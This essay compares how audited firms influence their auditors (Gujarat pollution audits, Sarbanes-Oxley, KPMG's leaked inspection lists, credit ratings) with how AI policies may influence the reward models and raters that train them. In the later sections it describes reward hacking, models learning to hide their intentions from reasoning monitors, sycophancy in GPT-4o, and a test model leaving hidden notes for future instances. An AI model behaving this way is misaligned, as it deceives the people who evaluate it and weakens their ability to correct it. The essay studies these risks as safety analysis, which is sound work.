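Retraining a reward model on known exploits may not be enough either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a reward model retrained to prefer responses that avoided known exploits. A policy trained against the retrained model still improved at first, then got worse while its reward kept rising.

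Replacing the reward model with a generally better one worked more reliably. In the November study, switching to any of three reward models trained on more data lowered rent and raised the gold reward, and the ranking of the three didn't reverse. Rent started at about 0.7 standard deviations, and with the Qwen model trained on 80,000 pairs it ended 0.38 below that of policies that kept the old reward model. Responses still became longer and more heavily formatted, as forecast. Similarly, Wolf and colleagues found that over repeated rounds of RLHF, larger reward models consistently did better than smaller ones, while averaging the reward models from successive rounds gave no significant gain over using the latest.

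## Which safeguards kept overseers independent

In 2009 a research team in the Indian state of Gujarat changed the auditing rules for about half of the polluting factories it studied and kept the existing rules for the rest. The evidence for most other safeguards is weaker because governments tend to adopt them everywhere at once, together with several other reforms.

### Assigned auditors in Gujarat

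Since 1996, factories in Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to submit an environmental audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution in the factory's air and wastewater, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which can fine a factory or cut off its water and electricity. But *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the factories, the auditors and the board all considered the reports unreliable.

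The scheme already had formal safeguards. Auditors needed a licence, which the board could withdraw for false reporting, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. However, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. The same team's report for its funders, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), adds that many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their auditing businesses because accurate reporting wasn't profitable.

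The experiment covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random 240 stayed under the old rules. The other 233 followed new ones for two years:

1. The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
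4. In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also back-checked some plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported 73% of these plants as emitting between 75% and 100% of the legal limit for particulates, a harmful kind of air pollution, and 7% as exceeding the limit. In the back-checks, 19% were in that range and 59% were above the limit.

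The clustering alone didn't prove that auditors were lying, because it could also have appeared if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or if a captured regulator had set the limit at a level they could barely meet. In either case the back-checks would have clustered under the limit too, and they did not. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, perhaps because it was cheaper for auditors to write down a number just under the limit than to measure.

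Under the old rules, the back-checks found 56% of readings within the limits across all pollutants, and auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher. The new rules reduced that gap by 23 points, or about 80%, but didn't eliminate false reports. Under the new rules, auditors still reported 39% of plants as just below the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. They reported readings as compliant 18 percentage points less often at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement didn't come simply from attracting more honest auditors.

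About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of this reduction came from cleaner wastewater, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

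The share of readings within the limits barely rose, because the reductions were concentrated among the dirtiest plants. These plants had the most to fear, since the board reserves its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had disconnected the utilities of about one plant in ten. If the board had never acted on audits, plants would have had little reason to respond to honest ones. Stauffer's *New approach to emissions auditing* reports a rough estimate that the new system produced a net benefit of $6,000 per plant, using Chinese prices for emissions because India had none.

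### Which part of the package worked

Every plant in the treatment group got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. The researchers judged their sample too small to test the parts separately, and they expected some parts to fail if used alone.

The formula for a self-interested auditor, who reports a problem when pL > dV, helps explain why. Random assignment makes d close to zero, because a bad report no longer affects the auditor's chance of working for that plant again. Back-checks raise p, the chance of exposure. The central fund stops a plant from making the official fee depend on the result.

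None of these measures would have been enough on its own. An auditor assigned at random could still accept a secret payment, or invent the readings and keep the money it saved by not taking them. With back-checks alone, a reputation for leniency would still have attracted customers. A higher fee with no checking would have made invented readings more profitable.

The accuracy bonus probably wasn't enough by itself either. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking proper measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than not measuring. Falling from the top pay band to the bottom cost only 17,500 rupees, so an auditor who cared only about that year's income would still have done better to invent the numbers. Auditors had also reported more pollution under the new rules in the first year, before there was any bonus. They may have feared losing future assignments or their licence after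 a bad back-check.

Some evidence suggests that the bonus helped. Reported pollution under the new rules declined during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to its trend, when the bonus began. It did not jump at plants under the old rules. But the researchers also drew new auditors at the start of the second year, and they showed auditors how the accuracy formula scored their first-year readings. Either change could explain part of the jump.

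### Random assignment in Italian towns

Italy provides a better test of random assignment alone. Italian towns must have professional auditors review their budgets, and mayors used to be able to choose them. In 2011, during the European debt crisis, the national government replaced the mayors' choice with a random draw. Each town switched when its current auditor's three-year term ended, between 2012 and 2015, so Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, could compare towns that had switched with towns still waiting.

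The draw cut many of the ties between auditors and mayors. The share of auditors who lived in the town they audited fell from 31% to less than 1%, and the share who served a second term fell from 57% to 1%. Towns then increased their budget surpluses by 8% and their debt repayments by 9% without cutting spending, mainly by collecting over 20% more property tax. The extra money came from taxing more property, not from higher rates, and the gains were larger in towns likely to have more undeclared buildings.

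The reform had a larger effect where the previous auditor was in a first term and could still hope for another. It also worked mainly where the new auditor lived at least an hour away. So random assignment seems to have reduced two causes of the old system's failure, the incentive to please the mayor and the influence of local ties, which a rule about fees wouldn't change.

The reform also brought almost 14,000 new auditors into the pool, so it didn't test assignment alone. In small towns, the newcomers accounted for much of the improvement. But Vannutelli found sizeable effects in larger towns too, where only experienced auditors were eligible. The study measures town finances, not the accuracy of audits. The national government wanted larger surpluses, though some residents may have preferred the old tax collection.

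Random assignment can also waste knowledge. In a later version of the abstract, Vannutelli reports that the reform worked better when auditors had more expertise, which suggests that independence does not fully make up for a lack of it. The reform was partly undone in December 2019, when large municipalities won back the right to choose the heads of their audit committees.

### Why more inspections did little

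While the Gujarat audit experiment was running, the same researchers tested a more obvious remedy, which was more frequent inspections by the board's own teams. They roughly doubled visits to a random half of the plants, from about two a year to four. Inspectors cited these plants for more violations, but the estimated reduction in pollution was only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could easily have been chance.

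In their first report, the researchers suggested that penalties came too many steps after an inspection to deter plants. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) offered a different explanation. The extra visits were assigned at random, so they found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the board chose itself. When the board chose, it visited half the plants less than once a year and might visit the dirtiest ten times. The paper estimates that a visit the board chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. This estimate comes from simulations based on a model of the board's decisions, so it is less certain than the experimental result.

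This is consistent with the case for random auditors, which is that a plant can't pick a lenient one. Inspecting plants at random, though, ignores what the board's staff already know about who pollutes. But an official who can choose where to inspect can also stay away from a friend's factory. A sensible compromise is to aim most inspections at likely offenders and choose the rest at random, so that nobody can influence which plants they cover.

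Gujarat's board approved changes to its audit scheme in 2012. According to 3ie, which helped to fund the research, a revised scheme from January 2015 provides for random assignment, set fees and rechecks. National audit rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also require random assignment, but they leave fees to later guidelines, and one clause still refers to audits that a company itself assigns. Even independent auditors can't do much if nobody acts on their reports. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that almost half of the posts at state pollution boards were vacant, and that the boards often depend on other authorities to close a plant or collect compensation.

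### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The United States took a more cautious route in 2002, after Enron and other accounting scandals. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act let companies go on choosing and paying their auditors, but restricted the relationship in several ways:

- **Consulting.** An auditor may not sell most consulting services to a company it audits. The company's audit committee has to approve any others, such as tax advice.
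- **Rotation.** The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years, although the firm can keep the client.
- **Hiring.** The audit committee, made up of directors independent of management, hires, pays and oversees the auditor.
- **Job moves.** A firm may not audit a company if one of the company's top financial executives worked on its audit for that firm within the past year.
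- **Inspection.** A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects audit firms. It visits those with more than 100 listed clients every year and the rest at least once every three years.

The Act applied these rules to nearly every listed company at about the same time, so simple comparisons of audits before and after 2002 can't separate the effects of the individual rules. They also can't separate the rules' effects from those of the scandals, since auditors had just seen Arthur Andersen collapse and may have changed their behavior for that reason.

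### Inspection by a public board

Of the five measures, inspection has the best evidence. Before 2002, American audit firms mostly reviewed each other. Deloitte's review of Andersen, released within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy, was favourable. The PCAOB, which now inspects them, is funded by a levy on public companies and brokers, so an audit firm can't dismiss it or cut its fee. In the formula, inspection raises the chance of exposure but doesn't change the value of pleasing the client.

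Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries, which gave researchers a comparison group. In a 2016 study of foreign companies listed in the United States, Phillip Lamoreaux found that auditors the PCAOB could inspect issued more going-concern warnings and reported more weaknesses in their clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The countries that refused inspection may have differed in other ways, but it's encouraging that all three measures moved in the same direction.

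Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett used the fact that inspections didn't affect every company's accounts at once. They found that share prices responded more strongly to earnings announcements after the new inspection system reached a company's auditor, which suggests that investors trusted the numbers more. The share price response measures investors' confidence, which might rise even if audits didn't improve.

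Inspection also changed which firms stayed in business. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the Act, and that they were generally of lower quality than those that stayed. Their former clients were then more likely to receive going-concern warnings from new auditors. In Gujarat before the experiment, by contrast, the reputable auditors were giving up. The loss of so many small firms did, however, leave their clients with fewer auditors to choose from.

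The published inspection reports seem to have had less influence on customers. Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman found that audit firms didn't lose market share when the PCAOB reported more deficiencies in their work. One reason may be that the Act keeps criticism of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problem within a year. Another is that managers may not want a stricter auditor. Either way, inspectors can't rely on bad publicity to make audit firms improve.

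The PCAOB picks most audits for inspection because they look risky, much as the Gujarat board picks plants. The 46% deficiency rate in PCAOB inspections is therefore not a reliable estimate of the rate for all audits.

### How KPMG got the inspection list

Inspection works only if the firm doesn't know which audits the inspectors will choose. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, had been getting worse inspection results than its rivals when it hired Brian Sweet in 2015 from the PCAOB, the board that inspects US audit firms. He told his new colleagues which of KPMG's audits the board planned to inspect that year.

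Over the next two years, KPMG received more lists. Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB, passed information to Cynthia Holder, another former inspector who had moved to KPMG. In 2016 KPMG staff reviewed the files again for audits on the list before the inspectors saw them. Prosecutors said that Wada, whom the PCAOB had passed over for promotion, was also asking for help getting a job at KPMG.

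The scheme ended in early 2017, after a KPMG partner heard about the latest list and reported it. The firm told the regulators and dismissed six people, including the head of its American audit practice. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle charges by the SEC, which also found that KPMG auditors had shared answers to internal training exams.

Suppose a firm performs 1,000 audits, 40% of them have serious deficiencies, and inspectors choose 50 at random. If the choice stays secret, the inspectors should find about 20 deficient audits. If the list leaks to the firm and it repairs those audits first, the inspectors will find none, although about 380 audits are still deficient.

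The case is evidence that KPMG feared the inspections enough to cheat, so they must have put some pressure on the firm. But the PCAOB learned of the leak from KPMG itself, and might otherwise have mistaken the better results for real progress. The Act's rule on job moves didn't help because it covers auditors who join their clients, not inspectors who join audit firms. A long ban on inspectors making that move might have kept Sweet and Holder away from KPMG, but it wouldn't have stopped Wada from leaking a list in the hope of a later job. If the PCAOB had waited longer to choose which audits to inspect, or told fewer employees its choices, he would have had less to leak.

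### Rotating partners and firms

Rotation is meant to keep an auditor from growing too close to a client. Requiring a new partner addresses personal loyalty and shared assumptions. Requiring a new firm also limits how much future income depends on keeping the client, because the firm will lose the client on a known date whatever it reports.

The evidence for partner rotation is disappointing. Gipper, Leuz and Hail used confidential PCAOB data to follow audit partners at many American companies. They found no sign that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that a new partner improved them, although new partners did put in more hours. Rotation doesn't change the audit firm's income from the client. Firms also prepare carefully for the handover, which may limit the disruption but means that the new partner inherits the old one's view of the client.

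Three former SEC chairmen told Congress that companies should have to change audit firms, according to Duflo and colleagues, but the Act only ordered a study of the idea (GovInfo). *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), by Congress's audit agency, GAO, weighed the possible gain in independence against the cost of changing firms and the loss of an experienced auditor's knowledge. It recommended waiting to see what the rest of the Act achieved. Nearly all of the large audit firms and companies in GAO's survey thought the costs would be too high, according to Accounting Today's *GAO* (2003), though they would have had to pay those costs themselves.

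The worry that changing auditors loses knowledge of the client has some support. Among American companies between 1990 and 2001, fraudulent reporting was more likely in the first three years of an auditor's work for a client. This doesn't prove that new auditors miss more fraud, because a company planning fraud may look for a new auditor.

Italy has long required listed companies to change audit firms every nine years. Mara Cameran and colleagues found that new firms there worked 17% more hours than normal in their first year but charged 16% less. They later raised their fees by more than enough to recover the discount. Departing firms charged 7% more than normal in their last year. Audit quality was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years. The European Union nevertheless adopted a general ten-year limit, which countries can extend, while the PCAOB considered rotation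 in 2011 and later dropped it.

The two experiences with random assignment help explain why firm rotation has a mixed record. In the Italian towns, auditors in their last permitted term seem to have been less lenient, as supporters of rotation would expect. But false reporting was still common under the old Gujarat scheme, which had a three-year limit. An auditor who lost one plant could find another, and a reputation for strictness would have made that harder. Rotation reduces the value of keeping one client, but it doesn't stop the next client from choosing a lenient firm.

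### Consulting bans and audit committees

The ban on consulting removes one source of income that an auditor might want to protect. It's easy to enforce because a company has to disclose what it pays its auditor. But research has mostly found no clear effect of consulting fees on audit quality, so the average benefit was probably small. The ban also doesn't change the fact that the company pays its auditor for the audit.

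Having the audit committee hire the auditor addresses the source of the problem more directly, because managers lose their most obvious threat if they can't dismiss the auditor. But the committee still works for the company, and its members often depend on managers for information about how the audit is going. Krista Fiolleau and colleagues followed one large company as it chose a new auditor after the reforms. The managers largely ran the process, and the competing firms tried hard to show that they would be responsive to management.

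One company isn't much evidence, but Lennox's study of auditor dismissals in the 1990s had already found that independent members tended to leave committees that opposed a dismissal. A rule that gives a committee the formal power to hire the auditor won't make its members willing to use that power against managers. Neither measure has evidence comparable to the Gujarat experiment.

### Who should pay for a credit rating

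Credit ratings raise the same problem in a simpler form, because the company issuing a bond usually chooses and pays the agency that rates it. Having investors pay instead would end the agency's financial dependence on the issuer. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave to the same companies, and found a larger difference when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Xia also found that Standard & Poor's ratings became more informative once Egan-Jones, a small investor-paid agency, began to cover the same company. Competition helped here because Egan-Jones's customers were investors rather than issuers.

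Investor-paid ratings are hard to restrict to paying customers. A rating is useful only if investors act on it, and once they do, others can learn it without paying. Investors may also prefer generous ratings, either because they are insurers that must hold more capital against low-rated bonds or because they already own a bond and don't want it downgraded. Charging investors doesn't guarantee good conduct either. In 2013 the SEC barred Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, from issuing officially recognised ratings of governments and asset-backed securities for at least 18 months, because the agency had exaggerated its experience in those fields.

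A smaller reform left issuers paying for ratings but changed when they paid. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, reached an agreement under which rating agencies would charge up front. An agency could then earn something for its work even if the issuer disliked the result and went elsewhere. This weakened the agencies' incentive to please issuers, but issuers could still shop around for better ratings.

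In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64–35 for Senator Al Franken's plan to have a board, made up mostly of investors, assign an agency to give each new structured security its first rating. These complex products were often built from mortgages, and their ratings had failed badly in the financial crisis. The issuer would still have paid for the rating and could have bought others, but investors would always have had at least one from an agency the issuer hadn't chosen. The board could have used a lottery or a rota, and could have sent more work to agencies with better records.

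During negotiations with the House, Congress replaced the plan with an order for the SEC to study the matter and act if it found a suitable system. Opponents, including the large agencies, argued that guaranteed work would give agencies less reason to improve, and that investors would treat an assigned rating as government-approved. The SEC published its study in 2012, held a public discussion the next year and never set up an assignment system. The agencies had an interest in that outcome, but some of the objections were reasonable.

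The hardest practical problem was judging which agencies deserved more work. Suppose two agencies each rate 500 similar bonds. Bonds rated by the careful agency default at 1% a year, as its ratings imply, and those rated by the lenient one at 1.5%. In a typical year that means five defaults against seven or eight, a difference that luck could easily hide. The board would need about ten years of results to be fairly confident. In Gujarat, by contrast, the typical back-check came ten days after the audit. A lottery would avoid judging the agencies, but it would give careless agencies as much work as careful ones.

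| Safeguard | Evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | Part of Gujarat's successful package; better budgets in Italian towns | May assign a less knowledgeable auditor; large Italian municipalities won a partial reversal |
| Back-checks and pay for accuracy | Part of the Gujarat package; reported pollution rose when the bonus began | Need a trustworthy second measurement soon after the first |
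| More frequent inspections | Little effect on pollution in Gujarat | Random visits missed many of the worst polluters |
| Inspection of audit firms by a public board | Several studies link it to better or more trusted audits | KPMG obtained the lists of audits to be inspected |
| New audit partner every five years | Little measurable improvement | The firm keeps the client and its income |
| Mandatory change of audit firm | Extra costs and weaker early audits in Italy | Gujarat's three-year limit didn't stop false reports |
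| Ban on consulting for audit clients | No clear average effect of consulting fees on audit quality | The auditor still depends on the audit fee |
| Hiring by an audit committee | Little direct evidence of better audits | Managers can still steer the choice |
| Ratings paid for by investors | Issuer-paid ratings differ more when more business is at stake | Others can use the ratings free; investors may want high ratings too |
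| Ratings assigned by a board | No trial in the United States | Judging agencies by defaults can take years |

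## Where corporate capture and AI feedback differ

The comparison between companies and AI systems is an argument by analogy, and it is easier to check when written out:

1. A company's gains depend on its correctors' verdicts, so companies try to influence their correctors, and some succeed.
2. Training makes an AI system's behaviour depend on its correctors' verdicts.
3. So AI systems will come to influence their correctors.

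A company that depends on an inspector has a reason to influence him, but it can do so only if it has something to offer and a way to offer it. When factories in Gujarat could no longer choose or pay their auditors, the auditors overstated compliance far less, even though the factories still depended on the audits. An AI system also needs a means of influencing its evaluators, and training will reinforce that influence only if it raises the system's score.

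The second premise is partly stronger than its corporate counterpart, because a fine is only one of the things a company weighs, whereas training changes the policy directly. But verdicts don't fully determine what a policy learns. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare a reward to an incomplete contract. Designers can't specify everything they want, so they can't be sure what the system is optimizing. In one of their examples, researchers trained a model to write code with security flaws, and it also began to suggest hiring an assassin to a user with marital troubles, which it hadn't been trained to do. A policy might therefore miss a tactic that would have raised its score, or learn one that nobody rewarded.

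Hadfield and Koh also resist modeling AI systems as the self-interested agents of existing economics, partly because it's unclear whether language models have stable preferences. So the premises make influence possible, but how likely it is depends on how a policy's abilities differ from a company's.

### What a policy can offer

A policy in training has no money, lobbyists or jobs to hand out, so it cannot offer the gifts that the Lake Charles inspectors took or the salaries that patent examiners could hope for. These are the best-documented ways of influencing an evaluator, and AI feedback is clearly safer in this respect. But an inspector can refuse a gift, whereas a rater has to read the policy's response to judge it, and the response may itself be persuasive.

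The advantage also shrinks once a system can act in the world. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) mentions a test in which researchers used GPT-4 to recruit a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA. An agent with a budget could in principle pay people, including its evaluators.

A single response is a weak means of influence, but training samples many responses. In each of Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, the policy wrote 8 responses to each of 64 prompts at each of 600 updates, or 307,200 responses. A tactic that appears once in 10,000 responses would turn up about 31 times in such a run, and training could reinforce it each time. A tactic that appears once in a million responses would have about a 26% chance of turning up at all, and about a 95% chance in a run ten times as long.

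AI feedback involves so many judgements that a policy can try far more approaches on its grader than any company can try on an inspector. This makes AI feedback more vulnerable, mainly to simple tactics such as flattery, which a policy will find by chance early in training. A policy is unlikely to find an elaborate scheme by chance, but one that can reason about its grader, as the later versions of o3 did, may work out such a scheme by reasoning.

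Companies in an industry also have to persuade one another to share the cost of lobbying. An AI policy doesn't need this coordination, because each update changes one set of parameters that every copy uses. The people evaluating its answers are still as scattered as the customers of a regulated industry, and each has little reason to check an answer carefully. This is another way in which AI feedback is more vulnerable to influence than regulation, though it doesn't create a motive for that influence.

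A lobbyist has to win over officials a few at a time, but Kolt quotes an estimate that a single AI platform could interact with billions of people. A developer can reduce the effect of careless raters by adding more raters, but this doesn't correct an influence that reaches all of them. Suppose 10,000 users rate a model on a ten-point scale, and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The errors mostly cancel, so the average is accurate to about 0.02 points. But if the model has made every user 0.3 points more generous, the average will be 0.3 points too high no matter how many users there are.

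### What lasts from one round to the next

Some corporate influence depends on a long relationship. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model of the revolving door, a company rewards lenient examiners only because it will need later examiners to be lenient too. An AI system that gains nothing from future training runs has no reason to build up goodwill, which makes AI feedback safer in this respect.

Replacing a model doesn't guarantee that its influence ends, because developers sometimes continue training from the previous version, and text written by one model can end up in the training data of the next. Hadfield and Koh cite a safety test in which Anthropic's model Claude, anticipating that its memory would be wiped, tried to leave hidden notes for future instances of itself. The test doesn't show that any aim survived from one model to another. A simpler possibility is that the raters themselves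 change, so that the influence can last even if the new model remembers nothing.

Developers can also undo a mistake faster than governments usually can. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made its GPT-4o model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff could see by 27 April that something was wrong and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours. By contrast, the Civil Aeronautics Board admitted no new major airline for almost four decades. However, rolling back a model can't reverse the effects it has already had on its users.

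Copying a system also helps developers diagnose problems. They can give two copies of a policy the same task, change one detail for one copy, and compare the results. Kolt adds that AI agents can keep detailed records of their actions, and that researchers can deliberately build deceptive agents to test safeguards. Regulators could not create a deceptive oil company to test their safeguards in the same way.

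Reward models can also be inspected. Wang and Huang point out that for many reward models, a developer can calculate how much a slight change in one quality of a response would change the score before training any policy. To look for unknown biases, Wang and colleagues collected 228 pairs of responses that the gold reward scored almost equally but the reward model scored very differently, then asked another model to describe how the responses differed. An economist would have to infer what an agency was really rewarding from the cases that happened to come up.

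These advantages over corporate regulation help only if a developer uses them. Inspection works best for qualities that someone has thought to look for, and the features that Wang and colleagues measured left much of the rent unexplained.

### Penalties inside and outside training

Fines and public embarrassment sometimes restrain companies, but they don't automatically restrain an AI system. Kolt draws on the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who argue that a penalty deters a robot only if the robot's algorithm counts it as a cost. A deployed model that misleads a user has no money to lose, and damage to its reputation may not affect its behavior.

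One could give AI systems their own money so that fines could deter them. Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create a conflict of interest whenever a system worked for somebody else. It makes more sense to fine the developer, which cares about money and can retrain the model. Still, ordinary legal deterrence is less effective on the system itself than on a company.

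Penalties during training directly make the penalised behaviour less common, so they don't have to work by deterrence. Wang and colleagues' policies earned less rent when the reward included audits with fines. A policy also can't appeal against an update or treat it as a business expense, as a company might with a fine. So AI feedback may be easier to enforce than regulation, as long as the corrector can detect the behaviour it is meant to penalise.

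If the corrector sees only part of the behaviour, a penalty may teach the policy to conceal the rest. Wang and colleagues cite a finding by Bowen Baker and others that training a model against a monitor of its written reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions. This resembles a company learning to keep incriminating matters out of e-mail, but the model can learn concealment from training alone, without a lawyer's advice.

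### Who does the correcting

Regulators have often known less than the companies they oversee, as offshore drilling showed. The gap may be wider with AI and could grow with each new model. Kolt quotes three legal scholars on the "basic tautological challenge" of asking people to monitor systems designed to outperform them. This gap is probably the most serious disadvantage of AI feedback, because most of the advantages above depend on somebody noticing a fault.

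Kolt also notes, more reassuringly, that AI agents often cause harm through incompetence, whereas the usual worry about human agents is disloyalty. A model that makes random mistakes isn't winning over its raters. But this is less reassuring as models improve, because a growing share of the remaining mistakes will be ones that raters fail to catch.

Developers can respond by using AI models as correctors. The prospect of a job in industry doesn't influence these models, and a developer can restart them before they adapt to the policy's habits. But they may have learned the same errors as the policy from similar data. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which reward models with the same initial training made correlated mistakes, and in which AI judges favoured models trained on data from models related to the judges. In their own experiment, they found some favouritism within model families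 but no sign that it made a reward model easier to exploit.

Combining reward models from different families isn't a simple remedy. Wang and colleagues trained a policy by giving each response the lower of two scores from reward models of different families. Outside judges preferred this policy to the starting policy 61% of the time, compared with 67% for a policy trained with a single reward model. Replacing people with models removes some routes to influence but adds a risk of shared blind spots. Which matters more probably depends on the task, since two models that share a mistaken belief about history can still test a computer program by running it.

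The developer's own motives look better than Enron's. Enron's managers wanted their auditor to approve the accounts whatever state they were in, but a developer pays for feedback partly to find out whether its model is any good, since wrong feedback leaves it with a worse product.

That reason is strongest where customers can tell good work from bad. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It later concluded that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the new model felt slightly off, but users in small-scale tests liked it, and OpenAI released it because of those results. The company had a commercial reason to listen to its customers, but in this case their feedback was misleading about quality. It then had a commercial reason to reverse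 the decision when the problem became obvious.

### Measurement error or capture?

A critic could accept all these comparisons and still think "capture" is the wrong word. If a speed camera can't read motorcycle number plates, motorcyclists can speed past it without being fined, but they are exploiting a fault in the camera, not capturing it. The reward models in Wang and colleagues' experiment were in the same position as the camera, and the researchers make no causal claim about real regulators. Wang and Huang's proofs likewise concern a fixed evaluator. On this view, "capture" is a more dramatic name for an old problem, measurement error, which is what the experiments measured.

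This is the strongest objection to the analogy, and it is correct about those experiments. The distinction matters in practice because measurement error is easier to correct than capture. A rater's verdict can be treated as the true quality of a response plus an error. With measurement error, the error depends only on the response, so a developer who has learned its size can subtract it, and more data will usually shrink it. With capture, the error also depends on how the policy has already influenced the rater, so a correction that worked for the last model may fail for the next.

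The best reply is that corporate capture should be compared with repeated rounds of training rather than a single run. A regulator deals with the same companies for decades, and developers collect feedback in successive rounds. Someone who uses one model every day may later rate its successor, and the developer may train the next reward model on that rating. A model could influence its evaluators in this way without carrying any aim from one run to the next, because its effect on the user would persist.

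Anyone who makes this reply has more to prove. Repetition alone doesn't produce anything like capture, as Wolf and colleagues showed with rounds of RLHF using an unchanging rater. The raters also have to change in a direction that favours the policy, and the change has to last until they rate again. Even then, Carpenter and Moss would not call it capture unless somebody had intended it, but a developer would have the same practical problem with or without intent.

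### Users who get used to flattery

Suppose users rate a flattering answer one point higher than an equally good plain answer. A developer is choosing between a flattering model and a plain one whose answers are actually half a point better. The flattering model scores half a point higher. If the developer knows about the one-point bonus and subtracts it, the plain model correctly scores half a point higher.

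Now suppose the flattering model has been on the market for some time, and the same users rate its possible successors. Their bonus for flattery, b, may have changed. A larger bonus leads training to produce more flattery, so let the effect of exposure be proportional to b, with s as the size and direction of that effect. Let d be the share of any departure from the users' original taste, b₀, that fades before the next round. Then

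next round's bonus = b + sb − d(b − b₀).

If s is smaller than d, the bonus settles at db₀/(d − s). The table uses invented numbers, with an original bonus of one point and d = 0.5. A negative lead means the plain model wins.

| Effect of using a flattering model | s | Bonus after many rounds | Flattering model's lead | Lead after subtracting one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes stay the same | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
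| Users come to expect flattery | 0.25 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Users tire of flattery | −0.25 | 0.67 | 0.17 | −0.83 |

The critic's reading fits the first row, where users have always overrated flattery and a correction that the developer worked out once will keep working. The second row shows the loop that the reply describes. The plain model's answers are as good as before, but users now find them cold, so the old correction selects the wrong model. If s were at least as large as d, the bonus would grow every round. The third row shows that a loop can also weaken the problem.

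The best evidence on which row is realistic comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of one model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, and had them talk to it every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings fell for the warm versions and rose for the cold ones at similar rates. People didn't find the warm versions more helpful at any stage.

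That supports the third row, at least for enjoyment, and suggests that developers who rely on first impressions will overestimate how much people like warmth in the long run. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* similarly admitted that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback in its update. A commentator quoted by Fortune thought that flattering answers probably win side-by-side comparisons, but that users hate flattery once it's everywhere.

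However, Kirk and colleagues also found that attachment grew, so a user can enjoy a model less and still be unwilling to give it up. Over the weeks, people reported more sadness at the end of their conversations, and the increase was steeper with the warmer versions.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested something closer to flattery. For three weeks, participants discussed personal problems with an AI that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, while a control group used no AI. Those with the agreeable AI felt increasingly understood by it, although their other ratings of the conversations stayed flat or fell slightly. They were also less satisfied with their interactions with other people than the neutral group was (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference was small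 and the measure exploratory, but this is what one would expect if the AI's agreement had raised the standard by which people judged everyone else.

Neither trial tests the full loop, because each participant used only one kind of AI. The ratings therefore can't show how someone accustomed to a warm model would score a plain one. In a separate study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 54.6% of 500 people chose the agreeable AI after short conversations with all three kinds, but this measures an initial preference, not whether it changes.

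The history of GPT-4o is closer to corporate capture, because users of one model influenced later ones. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that the new model was cold. Tangermann's *Leave 4o Alone* reported that the company announced GPT-4o's return just over 24 hours after saying it would withdraw its older models, and promised to make GPT-5 warmer. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* described customers who said they had cancelled in protest. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, it said that feedback from users who preferred the old model's warmth had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

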